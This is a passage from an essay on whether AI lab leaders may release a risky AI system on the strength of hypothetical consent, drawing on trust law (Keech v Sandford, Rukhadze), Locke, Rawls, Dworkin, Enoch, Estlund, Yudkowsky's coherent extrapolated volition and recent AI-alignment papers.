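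The strictness of those rules goes back to *Keech v Sandford*, which the English Court of Chancery decided in 1726. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, and the trustee then took a new lease for himself. He seems to have acted innocently, and the child could not have had the new lease. The Lord Chancellor, Lord King, still ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits he had made since the renewal.

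In *Keech v. Sandford*, which Casemine reproduces, Lord King said, "I do not say there is a fraud in this case." He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person in the world who could not take the lease. But he thought that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for the beneficiary, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

Lord King did not need to find out whether this trustee was honest, which would often be hard to do. The trustee knows how hard he pressed the landlord, and a child has no way to check. An honest trustee who wants the lease himself may also press less hard than he thinks. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell based the rule on this danger in human nature, not on an assumption that the fiduciary had behaved immorally. A flat prohibition spares the court an inquiry in which the fiduciary would hold most of the evidence.

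In 2025 the UK Supreme Court declined to relax the no-profit rule for fiduciaries. According to ICLR's *Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another v Rukhadze and others* (2025), the defendants had taken a business opportunity in breach of their fiduciary duties and argued that they would have made the same profits without the breach. The court held that this was no defence. Inner Temple Library's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) points out that it also doesn't matter whether the person served would have let the fiduciary keep the profit if asked. The fiduciary may keep it only if that person actually gave fully informed consent. Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court upholds strict fiduciary profit rule in Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025) adds that the judges left any major reform to Parliament.

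This precedent is awkward for anyone who defends lab leaders as trustees. The defence depends on what people would agree to, but under trust law a trustee who stands to gain cannot rely on that argument. A leader who owns shares in the company would have to give up his profit from the release or get humanity's informed consent to keep it, and getting that consent is impossible in practice.

The precedent concerns who keeps the money, though, so it does not prove that hypothetical consent can never make a decision legitimate. Some also criticize the rule because it can give a windfall to someone who has lost nothing. Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, questions the court's approach and at least part of the outcome. A leader could also avoid the problem of profit by owning no shares, although fame and influence would be harder to give up.

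A leader who owned no shares would still have to explain who made him a trustee. The child in *Keech* did not choose the trustee either, but somebody with a right to the lease had left it in trust for the child. Nobody had a similar right to place humanity's survival in the care of a company.

### Governments as trustees

John Locke applied the idea of a trust to government in his *Second Treatise* (1689). He described the legislature as having "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", chiefly to protect people's lives, liberty and property. The people could remove it if it broke the trust. Locke wrote that "the people shall be judge" of whether it had done so, just as anyone who appoints a deputy is entitled to judge the deputy's work.

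Locke's trustees are therefore a poor model for a lab leader. In his theory, people first consent to form a political society, and that society then entrusts power to a government. The trust limits power that people have already granted, and it cannot replace their consent.

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent tried to justify state power without that original consent. A state has power over everyone in its territory, including infants and recent arrivals who have agreed to nothing. They argue that it may hold this power only as a kind of guardian, for the benefit of those people, and may not treat them as mere tools or rule them arbitrarily. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) they extended the argument beyond citizens. They argue that international law puts each state in charge of one part of the world on behalf of everyone, so a state that claims the right to turn a refugee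 away at its border also owes her a duty.

Criddle and Fox-Decent's argument that people can be under a trustee's power without having consented concerns public power, which the law gives to states and denies to private persons. A lab leader can't easily rely on it, because a company does not acquire a public office by becoming able to endanger everyone. The argument seems more likely to count against the company, since it is a private body with power over people to whom it does not answer.

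Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, reached a similar view of states by considering how they affect one another. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compared a modern state to the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower block, and earlier states to the owners of separate mansions. Governments regularly make decisions that harm foreigners who cannot vote for them. Benvenisti concluded that governments must take those foreigners' interests into account and give them a chance to be heard, though governments may often still put their own citizens first.

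Officials have a better claim than lab leaders to be trustees of this kind, because voters chose them, or chose the people who appointed them, and can remove them. But an American president answers to a country with about 4% of the world's population, and has no more electoral reason than a senator to consider what the farmer in Bangladesh needs.

The gap matters less when an official blocks a release than when the official permits one. To stop an American company from releasing a system, an official needs authority over that company, which American law can provide. People abroad don't have to obey the order. They would lose the earlier cures, but few would say that a company owes strangers a new product by a certain date, whereas nearly everyone thinks it owes them some care not to kill them. An official who permits the release lets the company impose a risk on people who gave the official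 no mandate, and a national election doesn't provide enough authority for that.

Officials, unlike companies, can narrow the gap by making agreements with other governments. After smoke from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State, Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal settle the matter. In 1941 the tribunal held that a country may not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious damage from fumes in another country. The farmers had no vote in Canada, but their own government could press their case. An agreement about AI could give people in many countries similar protection before a system is released, though a dictatorship's signature is little evidence of what its people want.

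### Who could enforce a duty to humanity

Many lawyers doubt that anyone can be a fiduciary for a group this large and divided. English courts have long held that a private trust needs definite beneficiaries. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman left money for whatever objects of benevolence and liberality the bishop approved. Sir William Grant held that the trust failed because "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." A court could not have told whether the bishop was doing what the trust required, however trustworthy he was.

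In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), the American legal scholar Seth Davis made a related objection to the idea of government as a fiduciary. A private trustee usually serves a limited group with a fairly clear purpose, such as paying their pensions. Officials serve people with conflicting interests under laws with several purposes, so a duty to be loyal to all of them gives a judge little guidance. The objection is even stronger for humanity as a whole, because loyalty to the man of thirty may require the ten-year delay while loyalty to the woman of eighty may require the release.

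Defenders of wider fiduciary duties can point to charities. A charity for the relief of poverty has no definite list of beneficiaries, yet its trustees have duties that a public official enforces. Even the child in *Keech* needed an adult to bring the case. On this view, beneficiaries need not be able to sue, as long as someone independent of the trustee can sue for them.

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, examines who could enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity. The people the company promises to benefit cannot sue to enforce it. Delaware's attorney general could, and shareholders could sue directors who ignored the company's public purpose, although their interests are the most likely to conflict with that purpose. Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could bind the company at all.

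The attorneys general of Delaware and California used their position to obtain 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. The campaign doubts how independent this oversight is, since all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board as of September 2026. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

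Enforcing a duty to humanity from outside the company thus falls largely to officials who answer to the voters of two American states, one with about a million people. They may do the job well, and a court order from either state could protect people everywhere. But the farmer in Bangladesh cannot vote for them or legally force them to act against the company. If Benvenisti is right, American officials should at least give people like her a hearing before deciding not to act.

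## The case for acting on what people would agree to if informed

Lab leaders have no mandate from voters, and the law of trusts does not give them one. They can still argue that people would agree to their decisions if they knew the facts. In some cases, most people accept that this kind of hypothetical agreement can justify a decision.

### The patient and the bridge

An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent to give one, and she can't provide it. Nearly everyone thinks the doctor may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would say yes if she were awake.

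David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, pairs this case with one he adapts from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. You don't speak his language and the interpreter has not arrived, so you hold him back by force. He has not consented and is resisting, but he would want you to stop him if he knew the bridge was unsafe. The bridge case is closer to the claim about AI than the hospital case is, because the man is awake and lacks only information.

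### What the theories change about people

Anyone who asks what people would agree to has to say what would be different about them. The patient would be conscious, and the man at the bridge would know one more fact. Political philosophers have usually imagined other changes, often larger ones.

Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), treated the founding contract as an idea that limits what a legislator may do. He denied that any people had ever signed such a contract, but thought this didn't matter. On his view, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it, as with a law that makes one class hereditary rulers. If agreement is possible, the law counts as just, even if the people would probably refuse it when asked. A proportional war tax is just even though many taxpayers may think the war needless, because the war might be unavoidable. A levy on some landowners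 that spares others of the same class would be unjust.

A test of whether people could agree is much easier to pass than a test of whether they in fact would. The first test also assumes that a legislator already holds office, so it doesn't help determine who should. Kant himself rejected rule by benevolent guardians, calling a government that treats its subjects as children and decides for them how to be happy "the greatest conceivable despotism".

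Kant's own use of the hypothetical consent test shows the risk of applying it alone. He allowed only men with some property or trade to vote on laws, and apparently did not notice that excluding women conflicted with the test. Thomas Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, remarks that second-class citizenship for women would surely fail the test if men and women considered it together from a point of view that ignored their sex.

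In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their talents, wealth, convictions and social position. Because they don't know whether they are rich, for example, they can't rig the rules in their own favour. Rawls thought they would choose two principles. Everyone should have the most extensive political liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and inequalities should exist only where they benefit the worst-off. Some critics replied that only cautious people would choose these principles.

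Under T. M. Scanlon's formula, which Cynthia Stark (2000) quotes in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. The people Scanlon imagines know the facts, face no threats and want to find rules that others can accept too. One person's reasonable objection can be enough to defeat a rule.

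Substituted judgment, a standard in medical ethics, is the form of hypothetical consent that involves imagining the fewest changes to the person. When a patient can't decide, a proxy, often a spouse or an adult child, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. A daughter who would want every possible treatment for herself should still refuse it for a father who would have refused. If nobody knows what he would have wanted, the usual fallback is to do what is best for him. How often proxies guess right is an empirical question, but the daughter is deciding for only one person, whom she has known all her life.

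These tests can give different answers in the release case, where the choice is between releasing a system now and waiting ten years.

| Test | What changes about real people | Likely result in the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible agreement | Nothing, since it is enough that they could agree | Both options may pass |
| Original position | They don't know who they are | Cautious people wait, and gamblers may not |
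| Reasonable rejection | They know the facts and want rules others can accept | Someone must compare a young man's objection to the risk with a sick old woman's objection to the delay |
| Substituted judgment | They become able to decide, and keep their own values | The young man and the old woman may want different things |

Asking what humanity would agree to if it were informed is closest to substituted judgment, because it adds facts without changing people's values. Their disagreements about values therefore remain. A leader who removes those disagreements by imagining impartial people is using a different test, and needs to explain why real people should accept its result.

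### Versions for AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied hypothetical consent to a future AI far more intelligent than people. Its makers would have to give it a goal, and he didn't trust any programmer to write down the right one. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want and start from that.

He illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his words but disappoint him, and in a sense Fred wants box B. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were the kind of people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It is coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. The strength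 and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the extrapolated wish. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept another conclusion, and he would never understand some others. Spread is how unpredictable the answer is, and muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict one another. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should shut down safely or call a programmer rather than guess.

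Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should need much more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent something. An AI that followed this rule and found people divided over the release case would presumably hold the system back. Later in the essay he had second thoughts about putting the rule into the AI's first program, because it might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

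Lab leaders can't use Yudkowsky's proposal to justify their own decisions, because he thought people should seldom extrapolate one another's wishes very far. He wrote that a helpful friend should go no further than what you would readily agree to, since people guess badly and are too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. A leader who says that humanity would accept a one-in-five risk of extinction is extrapolating much further than a friend who says that Fred would choose box B instead of box A if he were better informed.

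Yudkowsky thought the AI's programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. But he conceded that they would still influence the outcome by deciding to defer to humanity and by choosing how the AI starts to extrapolate what people would want.

His essay also makes a good argument for preferring hypothetical consent to a vote. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. People today may be making moral mistakes just as serious, and a permanent decision based on their present views would preserve those mistakes. However, this is a reason to let people change their minds, which they could not do after a release that killed everyone.

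Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, shared the worry that some people would use AI to impose their values on others. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everybody, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about what matters. The task is therefore to find principles for AI that people can accept as fair despite their differences. He considered three ways to do this:

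- Look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons, such as basic human rights. A review of 84 documents on AI ethics found agreement on five broad principles, among them privacy and fairness. But companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little voice in them.
- Ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, would want chances for human control and might insist on the greatest benefit for the worst-off.
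- Combine individual views, either by adding up preferences or through discussion and voting. Gabriel places Yudkowsky's proposal among the attempts to add them up.

Gabriel thinks that an argument from the veil of ignorance may justify principles, but that a vote shows people have endorsed them, which makes the principles binding in a way they would not otherwise be. He suggests that AI which makes decisions on a national or international scale may need such endorsement.

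*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2025) proposes that AI systems should estimate what the people affected by a decision would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when the stakes are higher. The AI would follow a rule in routine cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual ones. In some cases, people would have to negotiate for themselves.

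To measure how good an agreement is, the researchers suggest multiplying together what each person gains from it, compared with what would happen if nobody cooperated:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here x is the arrangement, n is the number of people, and each Δu is one person's gain. If two neighbours gain 4 units each, the product is 16. If one gains 7 and the other 1, the total is the same but the product is 7. If either gains nothing, the product is zero. The measure therefore favours arrangements that benefit everyone.

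In the release case, the result depends on the starting point. An early release makes the man of thirty worse off than waiting would, if he cares most about survival, and waiting makes the woman of eighty worse off than an early release would, if she needs a cure soon. Somebody has to decide which option counts as the absence of cooperation, because the formula doesn't specify it.

Levine and colleagues tested four AI models on 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI system may open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. The models often got these cases wrong when told to rely on rules. They got nearly all of them right when told to simulate a negotiation, but their answers were much longer. The researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, so the experiment shows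 that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't show that real people would have agreed.

The paper gives little support to simulated consent in the release case. It calls actual bargaining "particularly crucial" in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement.

### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), assumed for the sake of argument that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose Rawls's principles. He then asked why this should matter to people who had never been behind it. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all." Your signature is a reason to hold you to a contract even if you misjudged your own interests, and that reason is missing if you only would have signed.

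Ronald Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One proposes to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to the proposal if someone had raised it before the game. This suggests that the proposal is so fair that only someone with an immediate interest in objecting would object, but it doesn't mean that he is breaking an agreement. If he could show that the proposal was unfair, the fact that he would have agreed to it would add nothing.

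In another example, you own a painting that you would have sold for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. A court may not make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday. The example is a good objection to Rawls, whose imagined people agree because they know less than real people do, but a weaker one to a lab leader who appeals to what people would accept if they knew more. The poker example still applies to the lab leader, since he may have no argument beyond the claim that his decision is sensible.

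Dworkin made an exception for the unconscious patient. Suppose a doctor gives the patient blood, and the patient recovers, undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. It matters that the patient would have consented at the time, because the doctor acted in line with the will the patient had then, and the patient lost nothing by not being asked. But the exception is narrow, because it concerns what a person would want given his own beliefs, whereas the leader's defence depends on what people would want if they believed things that most of them have never heard.

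### Whether the reasons do all the work

The poker example also raises a second objection, which Enoch sets out in five steps and calls the transitivity argument. Applied to the patient, it runs:

1. The doctor may give the blood because the patient would consent.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
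4. So the doctor may give the blood because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify the transfusion.

If the argument is sound, a lab leader should stop talking about consent and argue directly that the release is worth the risk. Hypothetical consent might still be useful as evidence of what is right. Similarly, a Christian who asks what Jesus would do can treat the answer as a sign that an action is right without thinking that the answer makes it right.

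The two objections are harder to answer together than separately. Enoch borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, between theories in which consent matters because it engages a person's will and theories in which it matters because it shows that she has good reasons. Hypothetical consent seems useless in the first kind of theory, because she hasn't exercised her will, and unnecessary in the second, because her reasons seem to justify the act without consent.

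Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 and rejects step 5. He compares the role of hypothetical consent to that of solubility in a biological explanation. Several physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water, and any of them would have the same effect on the organism. Solubility then explains the effect better than the particular structure does, even though solubility depends on physics. Similarly, the patient might want to live because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which. It may be permissible to treat her because she would consent, whatever her reason.

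This reply works best when the imagined change is modest, such as people waking up or learning a fact. It works less well when the change is that they become rational, because asking what rational people would accept is already asking about good reasons. Enoch thinks this problem is especially serious for David Estlund's "normative consent", which depends on whether it would be wrong to refuse. A leader can therefore appeal fairly safely to what informed people would accept. But if he adds that anyone who still objected would be unreasonable, he is again arguing about the merits of the release.

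### Principles without a right to enforce them

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent doesn't bind people as a promise does, but she denies that this is a defect. If a man weeds your garden without asking, he can't demand $25 just because you would have agreed to pay it, though he could if you had actually agreed. She concludes that consent must be actual to justify coercion. But most moral duties, such as the duty not to torture, don't depend on consent. Hypothetical consent can still help show which rules people have reason to follow.

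Stark separates whether a political principle is justified from whether people must obey it. The government of Canada may be legitimate, yet an American at home has no duty to obey its laws. If suitably idealised people would choose a principle, then real people have a reason to accept it. Showing that a state may enforce the principle requires a further argument, such as Rawls's claim that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. Stark calls justified principles "legitimate", but she doesn't mean that someone may impose them on others.

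Stark also answers the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification of a principle. On her reading of Rawls, his principles are just because people would choose them under fair conditions, rather than chosen because they are already just. Similarly, the result of a fair lottery is fair whoever wins. The comparison has a weakness, since a lottery has no winner unless someone actually holds it. Stark grants in a footnote that the imagined choice only represents a fair procedure, but she thinks reasoning about it is still the right way to find principles for people who disagree about religion and morality.

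Her defence could support a general principle for AI, perhaps that nobody may expose the whole world to a serious risk of death without independent review. It gives much less support to a leader who applies hypothetical consent only once, to his own product. He might reply that he isn't coercing anyone, since a release doesn't require anyone to obey him, but people still can't opt out of the danger. If your hypothetical agreement doesn't entitle the gardener to $25, it would be strange for it to entitle a company to risk your life.

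### Deep commitments and the final say

According to Enoch, whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters in the case at hand and whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose. Hypothetical water, for example, can't replace actual water for a thirsty person because it won't quench her thirst. He argues that consent often matters for the sake of autonomy, which involves two separate concerns.

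Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. The transfusion would save both lives, but Enoch is sure that giving it to the Christian Scientist is more troubling. Her faith is central to who she is, and she wants to go on living by it. The other patient may regard his fear as foreign to him and want to be rid of it. Enoch thinks giving her the transfusion amounts to an assault on her self, which isn't true of the man with the phobia.

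Enoch calls this concern non-alienation, which means being treated in line with one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes secure it, because people have their commitments even when they are asleep. He says he is unsure whether the doctor must let the Christian Scientist die. He claims only that her commitment counts for something, whether or not her religion is true.

The other concern is sovereignty, a person's right to have the final say over his or her own affairs. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates this, but sometimes he insists. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, and she may well be right about his health, but she is still failing to respect his sovereignty over his own dinner. Telling him that he would have decided differently under other conditions would not answer this objection,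 because the decision is his and he has made it. Consent to sex is a much more serious example. If a woman says no, nothing about what she would have said in other circumstances can make it permissible to go ahead.

Enoch leaves open how the two concerns are related. Sovereignty may matter in itself, or only because people who decide for themselves usually end up with what suits their commitments. The second view would be better for lab leaders, because there would be less need to ask people once somebody could predict their commitments very accurately.

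In his closing pages, Enoch says he thinks both concerns matter in politics, and he is especially confident about sovereignty. If a dictator governed exactly as everyone's deep commitments required, that would count in favour of his rule, but he would still be a dictator because nobody else would have a say. Enoch finds it ludicrous to force a policy on a political opponent and then assure him that his liberty is intact because he would accept the policy under suitable conditions. He concludes that attempts to base legitimate political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

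This conclusion depends on how people judge such cases, and someone who cares only about how well a country is governed could reject it. It also weakens Stark's argument less than it may seem to, because she doesn't use hypothetical consent to show that anyone has authority. But it is a serious problem for a lab leader who can appeal only to hypothetical consent.

### If people would agree to the release

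Suppose the leader in the release case somehow knows that informed people would agree to a release. He may treat this as evidence that a release is the better option, since they would be weighing a risk to their own lives. He may also conclude that a release would fit what those people care about. And he would wrong them less than if he released a system they would have refused. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. If boxing is wrong, for example, a boxer's consent to being punched might still make the punch less wrong.

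The leader can conclude more if informed people would refuse than if they would agree. The case of the Christian Scientist suggests that people's deep commitments can count against a decision even when those people have had no chance to speak. Many people might refuse to risk their children's lives, or object on religious grounds to a machine with such power. The leader would then have a strong reason not to release the system, and could act on it without waiting for a vote.

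Even if the leader knew for certain that people would agree, that would not give him permission to go ahead. Sovereignty matters less for the unconscious patient because she cannot decide anything, whereas the people the release would endanger can. He could reply that nobody can put a technical question to eight billion people, so in practice they are as hard to reach as she is. This reply has some force, and it would have more if there were no time to ask. But a doctor who could wake the patient by speaking to her may not rely on a guess about what she would say, and the leader could likewise publish his estimates or take them to a government.

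The bridge case supports the leader even less. You may hold the man back until the interpreter arrives, and then he can decide for himself. Similarly, the leader may keep the system from the public while somebody explains the danger. But you may not push the man onto the bridge on the grounds that you think he would have accepted the risk.

Another problem is that some people would not agree. A patient's consent covers only her own body. If 99% of informed people would accept the release, the remaining 1% would be 80 million people, and the leader can't justify the release to them by saying that the others would accept it. Majorities bind minorities in a democracy, but Kant thought they could do so only because everyone had first accepted majority rule. Nobody has voted on the release or agreed to be bound by a company's estimate of how a vote would go.

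Finally, whether people accept a decision may depend on whether they were asked. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, people might accept some danger to get cures earlier, but still object if a company took that risk on their behalf without asking them.

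## The case that only actual authorisation counts

Those who believe only actual authorisation counts think people are right to resent a colleague who takes a book without asking, and that asking matters far more when the stakes are higher. On their view, nobody may impose a grave danger on other people unless those people, or a body acting with their authority, have agreed to it. A well-founded prediction that they would agree is a good reason to ask them. Enoch's idea of sovereignty and several arguments from democratic theory support this position.

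### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should have authority because he has expertise. An example would be concluding that a lab leader should decide about AI because he knows more about it than most of the public. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he would ask such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He answers the apparent counterexample of medicine, where patients let doctors decide, by arguing that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

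Estlund's main reason is that people reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know what should be done. If knowledge gave them a right to rule, they could rule everyone who sincerely doubted them. He concludes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Objections from crazy or vicious people, such as someone who thinks his race should rule the others, don't count. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so an atheist could object to laws based on Catholic doctrine even if the pope did know God's will.

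In the release case, the leader's figures of 20% and 10% may be the best available. Other well-informed people would give very different figures, and some doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the risk. None of these people is crazy or vicious, so by Estlund's standard the leader's expertise cannot justify giving him the decision. The same applies to a more cautious leader who wants to wait.

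Estlund uses jury trials to explain what gives a decision moral force. A verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, because a trial is a public procedure that tends to find the truth. A vigilante who punishes a man whom the jury acquitted acts wrongly even if the man is guilty. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. A lab leader who makes the right choice alone is rather like the vigilante. The leader could reply that Estlund allows some private punishment where no public system of justice exists, and that no adequate public system exists for AI. But the lack of such a system would also give the leader a reason to help set one up.

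David Copp argued in 2011 that Estlund's reasons support only a weaker version of the acceptability requirement. He also pointed out that the requirement conflicts with the plausible idea that a decision is legitimate if everyone has actually agreed to it. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund accepts the conflict. He thinks people need room to change their minds, and sees no good reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification he accepted in college. Estlund admits that he gives little positive argument for the requirement and is mostly exploring what would follow from it. But his point about changing one's mind would count even against a release that everyone had voted for.

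### Equals and masters

Other philosophers object to one-sided power even where everyone agrees about who the experts are. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Daniel Viehoff starts from relationships such as friendship and marriage. Suppose a couple disagree about where to live, and the richer one decides because he pays the rent. He may pick the better city, but his greater power has determined how they live together. A procedure that gives each an equal say would let them settle the question as equals. Viehoff thinks citizens have a similar reason to obey democratic decisions.

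Niko Kolodny made a related argument in two articles, *Rule Over None* I and II, also from 2014. He thinks people have a claim against being the social inferiors of others, and that democracy helps to satisfy this claim by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Good decisions by a ruler do not satisfy it, because people are still the ruler's inferiors.

It is uncertain how far these arguments extend to AI. Viehoff and Kolodny write about people who have a continuing relationship with each other, and a farmer in Bangladesh has hardly any relationship with a chief executive in California. But the executive has more power over her life than most of her neighbours do. Equality also can't be all that matters. If it were, the leader could satisfy the public by tossing a coin between release and delay, since, as Estlund points out, nobody has any chance to affect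 the result of a coin toss and so everyone's chance is equal.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. A slave is therefore unfree even if his master is kind. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in nearly everything, but only as long as he is willing to. Burke had made much the same point about mild rulers in his letter to Langrishe.

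On Pettit's view, power stops being domination when the people subject to it share control over it. A leader who reliably did what informed people would accept would therefore still dominate them if they could not stop him. A stranger with a kitchen knife could kill you, but he isn't your master, because the law gives him strong reasons not to attack you and you have some say in that law. Laws can restrain lab leaders too, so how far they dominate others depends on how good those laws are. Pettit's argument doesn't favour either option in the release case, since a leader who keeps the system locked away could still change his mind.

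### Estlund's flight attendant

The strictest consent theory holds that nobody comes under another person's authority without agreeing to it. Despite his attack on rule by experts, Estlund rejects this theory. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), he points out that under the theory, consent given at gunpoint is void, but a refusal always counts, however bad the reasons for it. He suggests that a refusal may also be void if it is morally wrong, in which case the person who refused is under authority just as if she had agreed. He calls this "normative consent".

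In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund finds it implausible that refusing would free him from her authority, because Joe would then escape a duty by being despicable.

Suppose she then tells Joe to fetch bandages from an overhead locker, and he correctly believes it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. She has authority over Joe because he has a duty to follow even some of her mistaken orders. If he had to follow her only when she was right, he would have no more than a duty to follow good advice.

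Estlund thinks some wrongful refusals still count. If you refuse to lend your car to a friend who has often lent you his, you may be acting badly, but he is still not allowed to take it. A refusal of sex always counts. By contrast, a flatmate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund doesn't claim to know exactly which refusals count. He notes that taking the car would interfere with someone's property, whereas authority only places a person under a duty and does not permit anyone to do anything to him.

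This limit is a serious problem for lab leaders, because they need permission to endanger people. Releasing the system is more like taking the car than giving Joe an order. The theory is more useful to an official who orders a company to wait, because the company's refusal to recognise a reasonable order might be void.

### Objections to normative consent

One objection is that people cannot wrongly refuse an offer they never received. Estlund replies that if a person would be under authority whatever she answered, it makes no difference whether anyone asks her. A lab leader would welcome this reply, because it suggests that he need not consult people who have a duty to agree.

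The title of Gopal Sreenivasan's 2009 critique of Estlund, *'Oh, but you should have'*, suggests a natural doubt, since we often don't treat people as having done what they should have done. If a man should have bought a train ticket but didn't, the railway can fine him, but it can't claim that he paid.

Hagemeier raises a similar doubt in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited* (2022), published in an undergraduate philosophy journal. If a man joins Tony's criminal gang only because Tony points a gun at him, his consent is void, and it makes sense to treat him as having refused, because he wanted to refuse. If he joins eagerly, his consent may be void because crime is wrong, but it would be odd to say that he refused. His agreement has no effect. Hagemeier argues that a wrongful refusal likewise has no effect, but does not become consent. At most, it may be permissible to keep asking, a possibility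 he takes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano.

Hagemeier also argues that normative consent is redundant, a version of the objection Enoch faced in the case of the unconscious patient. If certain facts make it wrong for Joe to refuse, those facts may give the attendant authority directly. Enoch could reply that a patient's own motives matter even when they are not good reasons. Hagemeier thinks Estlund cannot give this reply, because his theory relies on moral reasons throughout.

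Estlund answers this objection in *Normative Consent and Authority* (Estlund, 2018). He grants that other facts explain why Joe must agree, but denies that this makes the duty to agree irrelevant. For example, if a drought causes a famine that causes a war, the famine is still one of the war's causes. William Edmundson observed in 2011 that Estlund relies partly on placing the burden of proof on his opponents, and Estlund concedes this. The dispute therefore remains open, but defenders of lab leaders would gain little from winning it, since they would still have to show that people had a duty to agree.

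Estlund also distinguishes between two kinds of hypothetical consent. The first depends on what the person actually cares about, as when surgeons must choose for a saxophonist who can't speak whether to remove fingers from his left hand or let a disease destroy his singing voice. The second, normative consent, is what anyone would accept if he did as morality requires. Estlund compares it with saying that you would have eaten a sandwich if you had had a duty to eat one. We can't infer anything about your appetite from that, or about what people want from a claim that they would agree to a release because they ought to.

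### Whether humanity could have a duty to agree

Estlund denies that a task's importance is enough to create a duty to obey whoever leads it. If your religion is true, a temple to your god might have enormous value, but I would not have to take your orders while you built it. I probably should do as you say, though, if you are organising the rescue of someone drowning.

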